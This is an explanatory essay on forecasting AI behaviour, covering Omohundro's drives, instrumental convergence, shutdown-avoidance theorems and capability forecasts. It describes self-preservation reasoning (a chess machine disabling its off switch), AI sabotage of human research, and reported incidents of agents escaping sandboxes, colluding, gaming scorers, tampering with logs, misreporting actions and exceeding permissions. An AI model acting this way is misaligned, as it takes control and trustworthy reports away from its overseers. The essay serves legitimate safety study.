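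Omohundro called faults like these vulnerabilities, because they use up an agent's resources without any benefit by its own standards. He argued that an agent with no vulnerabilities must choose as if it were maximising expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each outcome is. For example, a chess program might count a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A risky move that wins half the time and otherwise loses has an expected utility of 0.5. A safer move with a 30% chance of winning and a 60% chance of a draw has an expected utility of 0.6, so the program plays the safer move.

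John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed this theory in the 1940s, and it became a foundation of economics. It describes real people rather badly, but Omohundro thought it would describe advanced AI much better, because a self-improving machine would look for its own faults and remove them.

Evolution cannot search for faults in this way. Omohundro once watched a male bird attack its own reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car for hours, and it came back every day for a month. If its ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, the birds that ignored their reflections would have left more offspring. A self-improving machine could imagine such a situation and correct the fault before encountering it.

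The correction would not always be predictable. We can predict that the woman in Omohundro's example will stop driving in circles, but not which city she will settle in, because that depends on which of her three preferences she gives up. If she no longer prefers Palo Alto to Berkeley, Berkeley becomes her favourite city. If she gives up her preference for San Francisco over Palo Alto, her favourite is Palo Alto, and if she gives up her preference for Berkeley over San Francisco, it is San Francisco.

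A machine may also have little reason to correct a fault that does no harm. Suppose a company's three directors rank three cities as sites for an office.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Berkeley | San Francisco | Palo Alto |
| B | San Francisco | Palo Alto | Berkeley |
| C | Palo Alto | Berkeley | San Francisco |

Each director's preferences are consistent, but two of the three prefer San Francisco to Palo Alto, two prefer Berkeley to San Francisco, and two prefer Palo Alto to Berkeley. As a group, they have the same circular preferences as the woman in the car. Real boards vote like this and rarely lose money by it, because they stop voting once they sign a lease. A self-improving system made of many parts or copies might likewise keep its inconsistencies, as long as nobody could exploit them.

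Looking for faults also takes computing power that the machine could use for something else, and no evaluator can recognise every improvement. So Omohundro's argument supports the claim that self-improving machines tend to become more consistent more than the claim that they become fully consistent. We should expect their behaviour to be most consistent in situations that are common or where mistakes do the most harm.

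Some behaviour that conflicts with expected utility theory can't be exploited. A machine that would pay a penny to avoid any chance of a particular disaster, however tiny, violates continuity, one of the standard conditions for maximising expected utility. The machine may be too cautious, but a bookmaker can't use its caution to guarantee himself a profit.

### Four drives

Omohundro also predicted how these machines would behave. Any action uses some combination of space, time, matter and energy, and having more of them helps with almost any goal. From this he derived four "drives". His later paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), defined drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

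Efficiency means getting more from the same resources. Suppose another $1,000 of memory would let a machine solve 30 more problems a day, but another $1,000 of processors would add only 10. The machine should spend less on processors and more on memory until the last $1,000 spent on each brings the same benefit. Omohundro applied this rule to questions ranging from the size of the heart and lungs to what a machine should remember. The machine might keep a full record of meeting a tiger, compress less useful memories and delete those that will never help it again.

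A machine with a goal has a reason to preserve itself, because it usually can't pursue the goal once it no longer exists. Suppose a chess machine expects to win one game a day for 1,000 days, but there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off at the start. It can then expect 900 wins. If it could disable the switch by giving up five days of play, it could expect 995, so disabling the switch would be the better plan even if nobody had programmed the machine to fear death.

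Acquisition means getting more resources. Omohundro remarked that a chess machine might try to build a spaceship, since most of the universe's matter and energy is in space. He thought designers could build limits on resource use into a machine's goal, but expected the machine to be under some pressure to get around them.

Creativity, the last of the four drives, is the search for new ways to increase utility. It is the least useful of the four for predicting behaviour, because knowing that a machine will invent something doesn't help us guess what it will invent. Omohundro hoped that music, love and poetry could arise this way, but poetry would not obviously increase utility for a chess machine under his derivation.

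All four derivations assume that the machine's goal does not penalise the behaviour they predict. The chess machine would leave the switch alone if its utility function subtracted 200 wins for disabling it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives two more exceptions. A machine's goal might be to use as few resources as possible, or a machine might destroy itself to make way for a more capable one with the same goal.

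The derivations also assume that the machine has information about the switch and can affect it. Great skill at a task is not enough to produce these drives. Today's best chess programs are far stronger than any human player, but none resists being turned off, because they choose only among legal moves and have no information about the computer they run on.

### Bostrom's three routes to prediction

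*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) put Omohundro's idea into a wider account of how people could predict a superintelligent machine's behaviour. Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. A brilliant machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on a beach. But people might still predict such a machine's behaviour in three ways.

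- If the designers are competent enough to give the machine a lasting goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal.
- If engineers create the machine by copying a human brain in detail, it may inherit that person's motives.
- If certain means are useful for a wide range of goals, we can predict that an intelligent agent will probably seek them, even without knowing its goal.

The third is instrumental convergence. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that most people have no urge to fill out a tax return, but do it because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want. A forecaster who doesn't know what any of a town's residents want from life can still predict that most of them will file their taxes.

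These methods work in different circumstances. Designers can't rely on their own competence if training produces a goal they didn't intend. Copying a brain might damage the person's values, as Bostrom warned, and later enhancements might change them. Language models learn from human writing, so they may pick up some human habits, but they resemble humans much less closely than a copied brain would. Predicting behaviour from instrumental reasons requires the least knowledge of the particular machine. Bostrom expected this method to become more reliable as machines become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is better at recognising what would help it achieve its goals.

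### Why an agent would keep its goal, and when it would not

Whether a self-improving machine keeps its original goal through successive versions depends on how it judges changes to that goal. Suppose a machine wants to prove as many theorems as possible, and someone offers to make it want to win chess games instead. The new version would be satisfied with its chess but would prove hardly any theorems. The machine should refuse, because it judges the offer by its present goal.

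Bostrom argued that this reason is in a sense more basic than self-preservation. Software can copy itself or move to another computer, so the survival of one particular copy may not matter much for achieving its goal. But if every copy switched to a different goal, nothing would be left working towards the original one. The argument applies only to final goals. The theorem machine should change its subgoals freely, for example by giving up a method of proof that doesn't work.

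Bostrom also described four situations in which an agent might change even its final goals.

- Another agent may refuse to deal with it otherwise. If a factory machine's trading partner can read its code, and will cooperate only with machines that value keeping promises for its own sake, adding that goal may be the best way to increase production.
- Others may care what its goals are. An owner might scrap a machine whose goals he dislikes.
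- It may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate.
- Storing a goal can cost more than it is worth. A rule for a situation that will almost certainly never happen may not justify the memory it takes up.

Much the same reasoning predicts that a machine will usually keep its goals but sometimes change them. A forecaster can't foresee a change caused by a trading partner she doesn't know about, though. Even a machine that tries to preserve its goal might fail, since it may be unable to prove that its successor will share that goal.

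The argument also depends on the kind of goal the machine has. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* limits its claims to a future AI whose utility function is about the state of the world. It excludes the reinforcement-learning agents of its time, whose only goal was to maximise their reward. Such an agent might take control of its own reward signal, which researchers call wireheading. A machine whose goal is a high score from its evaluator could achieve it perfectly by changing the evaluator, while a machine whose goal is to produce theorems would become worse at that if its evaluator were corrupted. An observer may find it hard to tell these two machines apart until one of them has the chance to change its evaluator.

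### Whether "maximising utility" excludes anything

Almost any behaviour can count as maximising some utility function. The woman driving between the three cities may enjoy driving, or like to be in Berkeley in the morning and Palo Alto in the evening, in which case her loops waste nothing. Even the bird could have a utility function that gives a high value to hitting a bumper. Someone could watch an agent do anything and then invent a function that gives 1 to exactly those actions and 0 to all others.

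Knowing only that a machine will maximise expected utility therefore doesn't help us predict what it will do. Drexler (2019) makes the related point in *Reframing Superintelligence* that trivial agents can easily meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for rationality. To predict a machine's behaviour, we have to assume something about its utility function. Omohundro's drives follow much more easily if the machine's utility depends on lasting results in the world and little on how it achieves them, and if it can always achieve more of them.

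This assumption is reasonable for many machines that people would pay for. A company that orders a better battery wants the battery and usually doesn't care what order the machine ran its calculations in. But the assumption comes from knowledge of customers and training methods, not from the theorem, and it would be wrong for a machine trained to follow certain rules whatever the results.

### What the theorems on resources and power cover

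In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) expressed part of Omohundro's argument mathematically. They divide the universe into regions. A machine's total utility is the sum of its utilities for the final state of each region, and the machine picks the best plan its resources allow. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects its utility.

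Suppose a machine cares only about proving theorems in its data centre. Covering a nearby field with solar panels would take 10 units of energy that the machine wasn't using, and would later return 30. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan like this, which returns at least as much as it uses, a "cheap lunch". They prove that adding one to the machine's plan never lowers its utility. If the 20 extra units allow it to prove even one more theorem, covering the field is strictly better for the machine than leaving it alone, so its indifference to the field wouldn't protect anyone living there.

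They concede that the proofs are not difficult, and that the theorems will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro convincing. The theorems are useful mainly because they make the assumptions explicit. The model assumes that the machine always finds the best plan and knows exactly what each plan will do. Taking the field is also worthwhile only if nobody defends it. If a fight with the residents would use up 40 units, the machine should leave the field alone or offer to rent it.

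Mark Waser suggested in 2008 that intelligent systems would also have to become ethical, because cooperation and trade help with so many goals. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, a machine trades only as long as trading brings it more than taking what it wants by force. Both views can be right at different times, since a machine might cooperate with people while they are about as powerful as it is and stop once it is more powerful. A forecaster would therefore have to know the balance of power as well as the machine's drives.

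A better-known group of results is about keeping options open. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a large class of simple environments, the best strategy for most possible goals avoids shutdown and keeps many outcomes within reach. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on lets a machine choose among three others. Shutdown comes first in only 6 of the 24 possible rankings of these four outcomes, so a machine with a randomly chosen ranking has a 75% chance of preferring to stay on. If staying on let it choose among a hundred outcomes, the chance would be about 99%.

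These numbers depend on picking the ranking at random, which is not how developers choose goals. A company that trains a model to accept shutdown is trying to produce one of the unusual rankings. The 2021 theorem also describes the best possible strategy, while training produces systems that are good at some things and bad at others. Turner himself later warned against treating the theorem as evidence about trained systems.

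Later work has tried to close this gap. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many decision-making methods that do not always pick the best option, provided that changing the goal would redirect the choice. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered trained systems. Many goals can fit the rewards a system received in training but differ in situations it has never met. Krakovna and Kramár proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, a system that has learned one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown when it first gets the choice.

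Whether this applies to today's models depends on whether training gives them goals of this kind, and on which of the goals that fit the training it tends to favour. If training strongly favours goals that include obeying people, counting all the possible goals would give the wrong answer. The theorems therefore support a prediction about trained systems only if certain conditions hold, which researchers have not yet established.

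### Drexler's alternative to the single agent

Drexler questions whether improvement requires an agent with a lasting goal. He describes AI development as a collection of services. One system might design chips, another write training code and a third test the results, with people guiding the work. Each service could help to improve the others, so progress could be recursive without any machine redesigning itself. This process could produce agents, among other things, but would not need them to continue.

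He expects self-modifying agents to become less useful as they become easier to build, because by then the services would already provide most of what people wanted from them. He also uses the orthogonality thesis to argue against instrumental convergence. If a machine can have almost any goal, it can have a narrow one, such as translating a document by noon within a fixed budget. That goal gives it little reason to acquire extra resources such as a power station. A system of many rational agents also need not behave like a single agent with a utility function, as in the example of the company with three directors.

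This describes fairly well how AI companies work now, with people choosing the projects and models doing much of the engineering, but companies may not keep working this way. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would beat systems that only give advice, because an agent can act without waiting for a person and can choose which data to collect. AI companies have since put much effort into agents, so at least some customers seem to agree with Branwen.

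Drexler accepts that AI services could help people to build dangerous agents, and that avoiding agent-like behaviour in a system of services needs more study. But if his model is right, a forecaster would predict behaviour better from the tasks, budgets and permissions that people assign than from a theory of what rational agents want.

### Reasons for a machine not to improve itself

The law professor Peter Salib starts from many of Omohundro's premises but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024), he argues that if a more capable AI with different goals would be dangerous to people, it would also be dangerous to the AI that created it. A machine trying to preserve itself and its goal would therefore have reason to avoid improving itself.

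Giving the successor the same goal may not solve the problem. If a machine's goal is to maximise the paper clips it makes itself, a successor with a copy of that goal will try to maximise its own paper clips, and the two will compete for steel. They could instead share a single goal, such as maximising the total number of paper clips. But training can teach a system to value something that only accompanied the intended goal during training. Salib cites an AI that researchers trained to open chests with keys, in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although the extra keys were worthless. Similarly, a machine that had learned to value bending wire might build a successor that valued casting metal, and each machine's work would waste material the other could use.

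The outcome depends on the order in which AI learns to recognise this danger, to improve itself and to give a successor the goals it wants. Salib thinks recognising the danger is easiest, because most people can understand it, while only a few can improve the best AI systems and nobody knows how to make a much more capable system share a chosen goal. He therefore predicts that progress will plateau once AI reaches roughly human level, at least if the decision is left to the AI systems.

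Readers objected that a machine could improve without creating a rival, for instance by buying faster processors or running more copies of itself. Salib accepts that better hardware would carry less risk, but thinks people might notice a machine trying to build a chip factory. Copies could still become competitors if each cared only about its own results. In a reply on the Alignment Forum, Salib added that a machine that edits its own code could also end up with different goals. It might stop just before its goals changed, but probably only if it understood its own workings well enough to foresee the change.

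A machine may have reason to upgrade itself even at the risk of losing its goal. Suppose an upgrade would make a machine ten times as productive, but there is a 30% chance that its successor will make no paper clips. The expected output is still seven times the present level, so a machine whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible should accept. It should refuse only if the chance of keeping the goal is below 10%, or if waiting would make the upgrade much safer. A machine whose goal is to keep one room clean, and which already succeeds 99% of the time, has at most one percentage point to gain and should refuse the same upgrade. Salib's and Omohundro's predictions therefore both depend on whether the machine's goal is open-ended.

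Salib recognises that companies racing one another could keep building more capable systems, whatever the existing systems preferred. He suggests that AI systems might cooperate to prevent this, perhaps by showing one another their code, and might sabotage human research. Anthropic's models already do a large share of the company's AI research, but under human supervision, so their work is a poor test of what a machine would do if it could decide for itself.

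### Selection among many machines

Even if most machines refused to improve themselves, the few that did could come to matter most. For example, if 99 cautious machines never copied themselves and one incautious machine doubled its numbers every month, with nothing to stop it, there would be 1,024 copies of the incautious machine after ten months, or 91% of the total. To predict what most machines would be like, a forecaster would have to know which kinds spread fastest, because the preferences of a typical early machine would be a poor guide.

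Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour selfish AI systems. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, some kinds survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks argued that competing AI systems meet all three conditions, and that selection usually favours selfishness unless special circumstances support cooperation.

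The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that these conditions are only a minimum. Much of AI development looks more like breeding animals than like life in the wild, because developers decide which models to keep and can choose obedient ones. Developers also borrow ideas from one another and replace whole designs at once, whereas natural selection mostly makes small changes within separate family lines. Companies can compete fiercely without producing aggressive machines, just as dog breeders can compete fiercely without producing aggressive dogs.

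But breeders can also get traits they did not want. Many bulldogs have trouble breathing because people bred them for flat faces. Similarly, a developer who selects models that seem obedient in tests might get models that are good at seeming obedient. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision. Selection could then favour the systems that are best at surviving and taking resources, which could be very dangerous.

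In that case, selection and Omohundro's argument would lead to similar predictions for different reasons. A machine might resist being switched off because it had worked out that survival served its goal, or because the machines that didn't resist were gone. Under human control the predictions can differ, since developers can keep selecting machines that allow people to switch them off. A forecaster may therefore learn more from knowing who decides which versions survive than from knowing how intelligent the machines are.

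### What a forecaster could expect

Omohundro compared his machines to companies that exist to make a profit. Someone who knew only that a new company had opened could predict that it would want cash, cheap supplies and the right to stay in business, but not whether it sold shoes or insurance. Similarly, if a machine has an open-ended goal, understands its own situation and can act without much supervision, we can expect it to tend to keep its goal, stay in operation and gain resources where they are easy to get. Other considerations could outweigh any of these tendencies.

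The common pattern does not include the machine's goal. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paper clips might both begin by buying computers, and an observer could tell them apart only by how they used those computers. The pattern also does not include the machine's methods, which may be ones that nobody has imagined.

Timing is just as uncertain, because Omohundro did not know when machines like this would arrive, and his argument gives no rate at which a system would remove its inconsistencies. A machine that expected to be stronger next year might also do better to wait until then to act. So a system that makes no attempt to gain resources might have a narrow goal or no lasting goal, lack the ability, or have reason to wait. A forecaster could not tell which from convergence alone and would have to examine the system itself.

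## How well the behaviour of actual AI systems has been predicted

No AI system yet improves itself without people, so predictions about today's systems are only indirect evidence about a machine that would. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that its agents had a 46% success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. People remain central to the work. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind its models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

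If forecasters fail when people choose every change to a system, they will probably do no better when the system chooses its own changes. We would learn less about self-improving systems from their success, because it may depend on people choosing the changes. Forecasters' record also varies a great deal between predicting a model's overall ability, how consistently it acts, and what it will do in a particular case.

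### Pace and overall capability

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been fairly easy to predict for the past two years. The research organisation Epoch AI sets the index's scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, 150 points. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Thirteen models set a record between then and June 2026, and all were within about 2.2 points of a straight line, which is less than two months of progress.

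GPT-6 Astra was a fairer test of Epoch's trend line than the scores used to draw it, because Epoch used data from 1 September 2026, in which the latest record dated from June. The line's value for 3 September, the day OpenAI began to release Astra, was 165.3 points, and Lee reports a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. But Epoch's 90% interval for that date ran from 162.0 to 170.8, so even a model that only matched June's record of 162.5 would have fallen inside it. Scores also shift a little when Epoch updates the index. GPT-5.6 Sol had 161.1 points in the September data and has 162 in Lee's analysis, and Barry (2026) describes a change to the index's statistics in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

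For 19 November the line gives 168.3, with an interval from 164.7 to 174.4. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra two days earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That model and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now top the index, so both should score above 164.7 unless the scale has changed. The interval is nearly ten points wide, or about eight months of progress, so even this steady trend gives only a rough prediction.

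The same method would have failed badly two years earlier. Before reasoning models, the best score rose by about six points a year. Someone who extended that line from September 2024 would have expected about 145 points in September 2026, 21 fewer than Astra scored. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024 and finds that progress became 90% faster. The older scores had also risen in a roughly straight line, so forecasters could not have predicted the acceleration from them.

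Progress at individual companies has also been less steady than the overall trend. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. OpenAI led for most of the time in between, so its trend and the overall trend were almost the same. Someone forecasting Anthropic's models from Anthropic's own record would have missed its acceleration, even though the overall record was still rising at the expected rate.

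Forecasts of particular AI achievements have been wrong in both directions, some too early and others too late. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median answer was 2030 among experts and 2035 among superforecasters. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had given an 8.6% chance of this happening so early, and the superforecasters 2.3%. In 2026 the institute judged from recent benchmark results that the median expert on a newer panel was again substantially underestimating progress.

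*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred so far. According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, one of its early charts showed AI by now completing software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. On his figures, the original scenario overestimated the length of real tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100.

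Part of that factor comes from comparing different kinds of task. The chart used METR's scale, which measures a task by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer. Someone who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster, and Naam acknowledges that the scenario's writers expected such a gap. Allowing for this gap would still leave the scenario's figure more than ten times too high. The forecast was also a scenario rather than a set of best guesses, and Kokotajlo's central estimate at the time was about a year later.

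The choice of an 80% success rate matters too. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so the task length at which they succeed half the time is probably close to two hours, much longer than 16 minutes. Their success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose fairly fast, from 13% in March to 35% in October. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved, so some of this rise may not be due to greater ability.

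Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, by contrast predicted too little progress. In January 2026, the best model could complete software tasks that take people about five hours, with a 50% success rate. She predicted that this task length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in March she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). However, the 95% confidence interval for that model was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly.

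If the uncertainty in a measurement is wider than the forecast's range, nobody can say whether the forecast was right. Long forecasts often have this problem. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Whether a forecast turns out too low or too high also depends on how progress is measured. The institute's experts underestimated test scores, while Naam finds that *AI 2027* overestimates the pace of progress on the work that tests are supposed to represent. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A forecaster could therefore predict the index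 almost perfectly and still be wrong about when a model could replace a researcher.

### Whether more capable models behave more consistently

Omohundro expected self-improvement to remove inconsistencies, so more capable models should be more coherent if his argument applies to them. Experimental results on this seem to conflict.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world and repeatedly asked language models which of two they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first. They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce each model's choices. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, and the researchers measured capability with MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge.

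The better a model did on the exam, the better a single utility function fitted its choices. Circular preferences, like those of the woman driving between three cities, also became rarer. Choosing between each pair of three options by coin toss would produce a circle a quarter of the time, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%. These models also came closer to valuing gambles by their expected utility.

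Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's choices implied a higher value for lives in some countries than in others, which OpenAI presumably never intended. Coherent preferences appeared roughly as Omohundro's theory would suggest, but no one could have used the theory to predict what those preferences would be. Larger models also gave answers more opposed to future changes in their values. This resembles the prediction that agents protect their goals, though the models were only answering questions and had no opportunity to protect anything.

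In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes instead of preferences. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into bias, which stays the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They measured incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance.

Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0%. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same squared error, but its average answer is correct, so all its error comes from variance and its incoherence is 100%.

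Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. They also trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. In every case, the longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent its failures became. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones, and they were less coherent when imitating the search program.

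Incoherence is a share of a model's error, so a model can become more incoherent while making fewer mistakes.

| | Squared error from bias | Squared error from variance | Total | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Larger model | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |

The larger model is more accurate, with lower bias and less variance in its answers, but its incoherence is higher because its bias has fallen faster than its variance. Something similar happened in the search task, where larger models learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

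The two sets of results can therefore both be right. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between two short descriptions and averaged over many answers, which removes most of the random variation. Hägele and colleagues measured that variation in tasks with many steps, where a small early mistake can affect every later step. A model might have stable preferences and still pursue them erratically, as people often do. Both sets of experiments compared different models that people had trained, so size, data and training method may all have varied together. Neither followed one system as it repeatedly changed itself.

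If a model's errors are mostly bias, testers who have seen a few can predict the rest, but every copy of the model will make the same mistakes. If the errors are mostly variance, nobody can predict which attempt will fail, though the failure rate may be quite stable. Averaging the answers from ten independent attempts cuts variance by a factor of ten. That helps with a calculation, but not with an irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

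### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A developer may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to people who send millions. Suppose one request in 10,000 would make the model do something seriously wrong. A test of 1,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of including one, so the developer would usually see no failures, while a million requests from users would include about a hundred. Counting failures in tests is therefore a poor way to find this kind of danger.

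A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so testers can calculate how likely it is to produce a particular harmful answer even if it never does. Some requests make that answer far more likely than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability in a set of requests tends to rise in a regular way with the size of the set, which let them estimate it for larger sets than they had tested.

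The pattern is easiest to see with each probability written as a power of ten. In the invented example below, the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, so the exponent moves a third of the way to zero when the number of requests grows tenfold. The remaining rows show the highest probabilities if this continues.

| Number of requests | Highest chance of the harmful answer on any one request | Source of the figure |
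|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The model almost never gave the harmful answer in the tests, but according to the forecast, at least one of a million requests would probably get it after a few tries.

In one experiment, Jones and colleagues tried to predict how often a model would give away dangerous information about 19 substances. For each substance, they drew 1,000 random test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests. They used only the sets in which no request had a high chance of producing the information to predict how many later requests would. They tracked a few telling keywords instead of whole answers to make the numbers large enough to study. The forecasts worked well across these settings. Across the whole study, which also covered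 actions such as seeking power, the forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as in the tests.

The shape of the curve matters a great deal. A standard alternative, which assumes that the probabilities follow a log-normal distribution, gave moderately low estimates for the most dangerous requests, and this led to extremely low estimates of how often the behaviour would occur. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same branch of statistics, extreme value theory, to estimate how likely a model is to meet at least one request whose risk exceeds some limit. If a fraction q of all requests exceed the limit, the chance of meeting at least one among n requests is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a million, the chance over a million requests is about 63%.

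This is probably the most successful work on predicting a model's behaviour, but it depends on testers knowing which behaviour to look for, users sending the same kinds of request as the testers, and the model staying the same. A self-improving machine would not meet the last condition, because it is designed to change. The methods need only a fairly small number of tests, so they would still be useful for a version that developers held fixed for a while.

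### The Hugging Face incident

None of these methods would have helped predict behaviour that nobody had thought to measure. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the most detailed outside inquiry into the incident. Two of the investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, and they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

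About 1,200 agents each worked in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them apart. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had set up an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept this method, and also tried to tamper with logs. The agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

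Researchers had foreseen most of the individual behaviours. Eurisko and the Darwin Gödel Machine had produced programs that fooled their evaluators, and most of the forecasters on Kirgis's team expected their agents to take shortcuts. Omohundro's argument suggests that an agent will seek whatever helps it reach its goal, including access it does not have. Greenblatt himself had published work in 2023 on safeguards against secret cooperation between copies of a model. Someone who had read all this could reasonably have predicted that capable agents would sometimes cheat, look for a way out of a closed environment and help one another.

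The event still surprised people who knew that work well. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls it "an absolutely wild incident" and a major warning shot. She was already familiar with this type of behaviour, having argued in 2022 that ordinary training methods could produce AI systems that deceive people and seek control. We can't tell from her surprise what probability she would have given the event beforehand, but it suggests that her general warning had not led her to expect it at a particular time, place or scale.

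How the agents organised themselves was probably the hardest part to foresee. The designers had treated each agent as a separate trial, and a forecaster who extrapolated from one agent to 1,200 would have left out the message board. One reader of Cotra's article offered the simple explanation that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator are all useful to a system that is trying very hard to complete its task. This explanation makes the behaviour easy to understand afterwards, but it would fit many other actions equally well.

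The investigation also left much of the cause unexplained. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to establish whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Until investigators answer these questions, forecasters cannot say with much confidence whether a given change in training would prevent another incident.

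After July, it was much easier to predict that OpenAI would find more incidents of the same kind, though hardly anyone would have guessed which systems were involved. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists several others that OpenAI has since disclosed, in which its agents broke into Australia's public health insurance system, a service for Ruby programmers and a German coding forum. Its agents had also targeted websites of two US government bodies.

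### What tests caught in GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests the model described its actions inaccurately. It also tended to do more than it had permission to do, without checking with the user.

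Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new version had improved at complex tasks and was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. It also sometimes used outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

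This type of behaviour was also foreseeable. An agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle will sometimes meet one that somebody put there on purpose, such as a missing permission. But OpenAI had already planned a launch date, so it presumably expected the model to pass. The trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index could have been used to predict correctly that the next version would be more capable, but not whether it would be more honest. GPT-6 Astra's good results did not carry over to the next version, even though people had chosen the changes.

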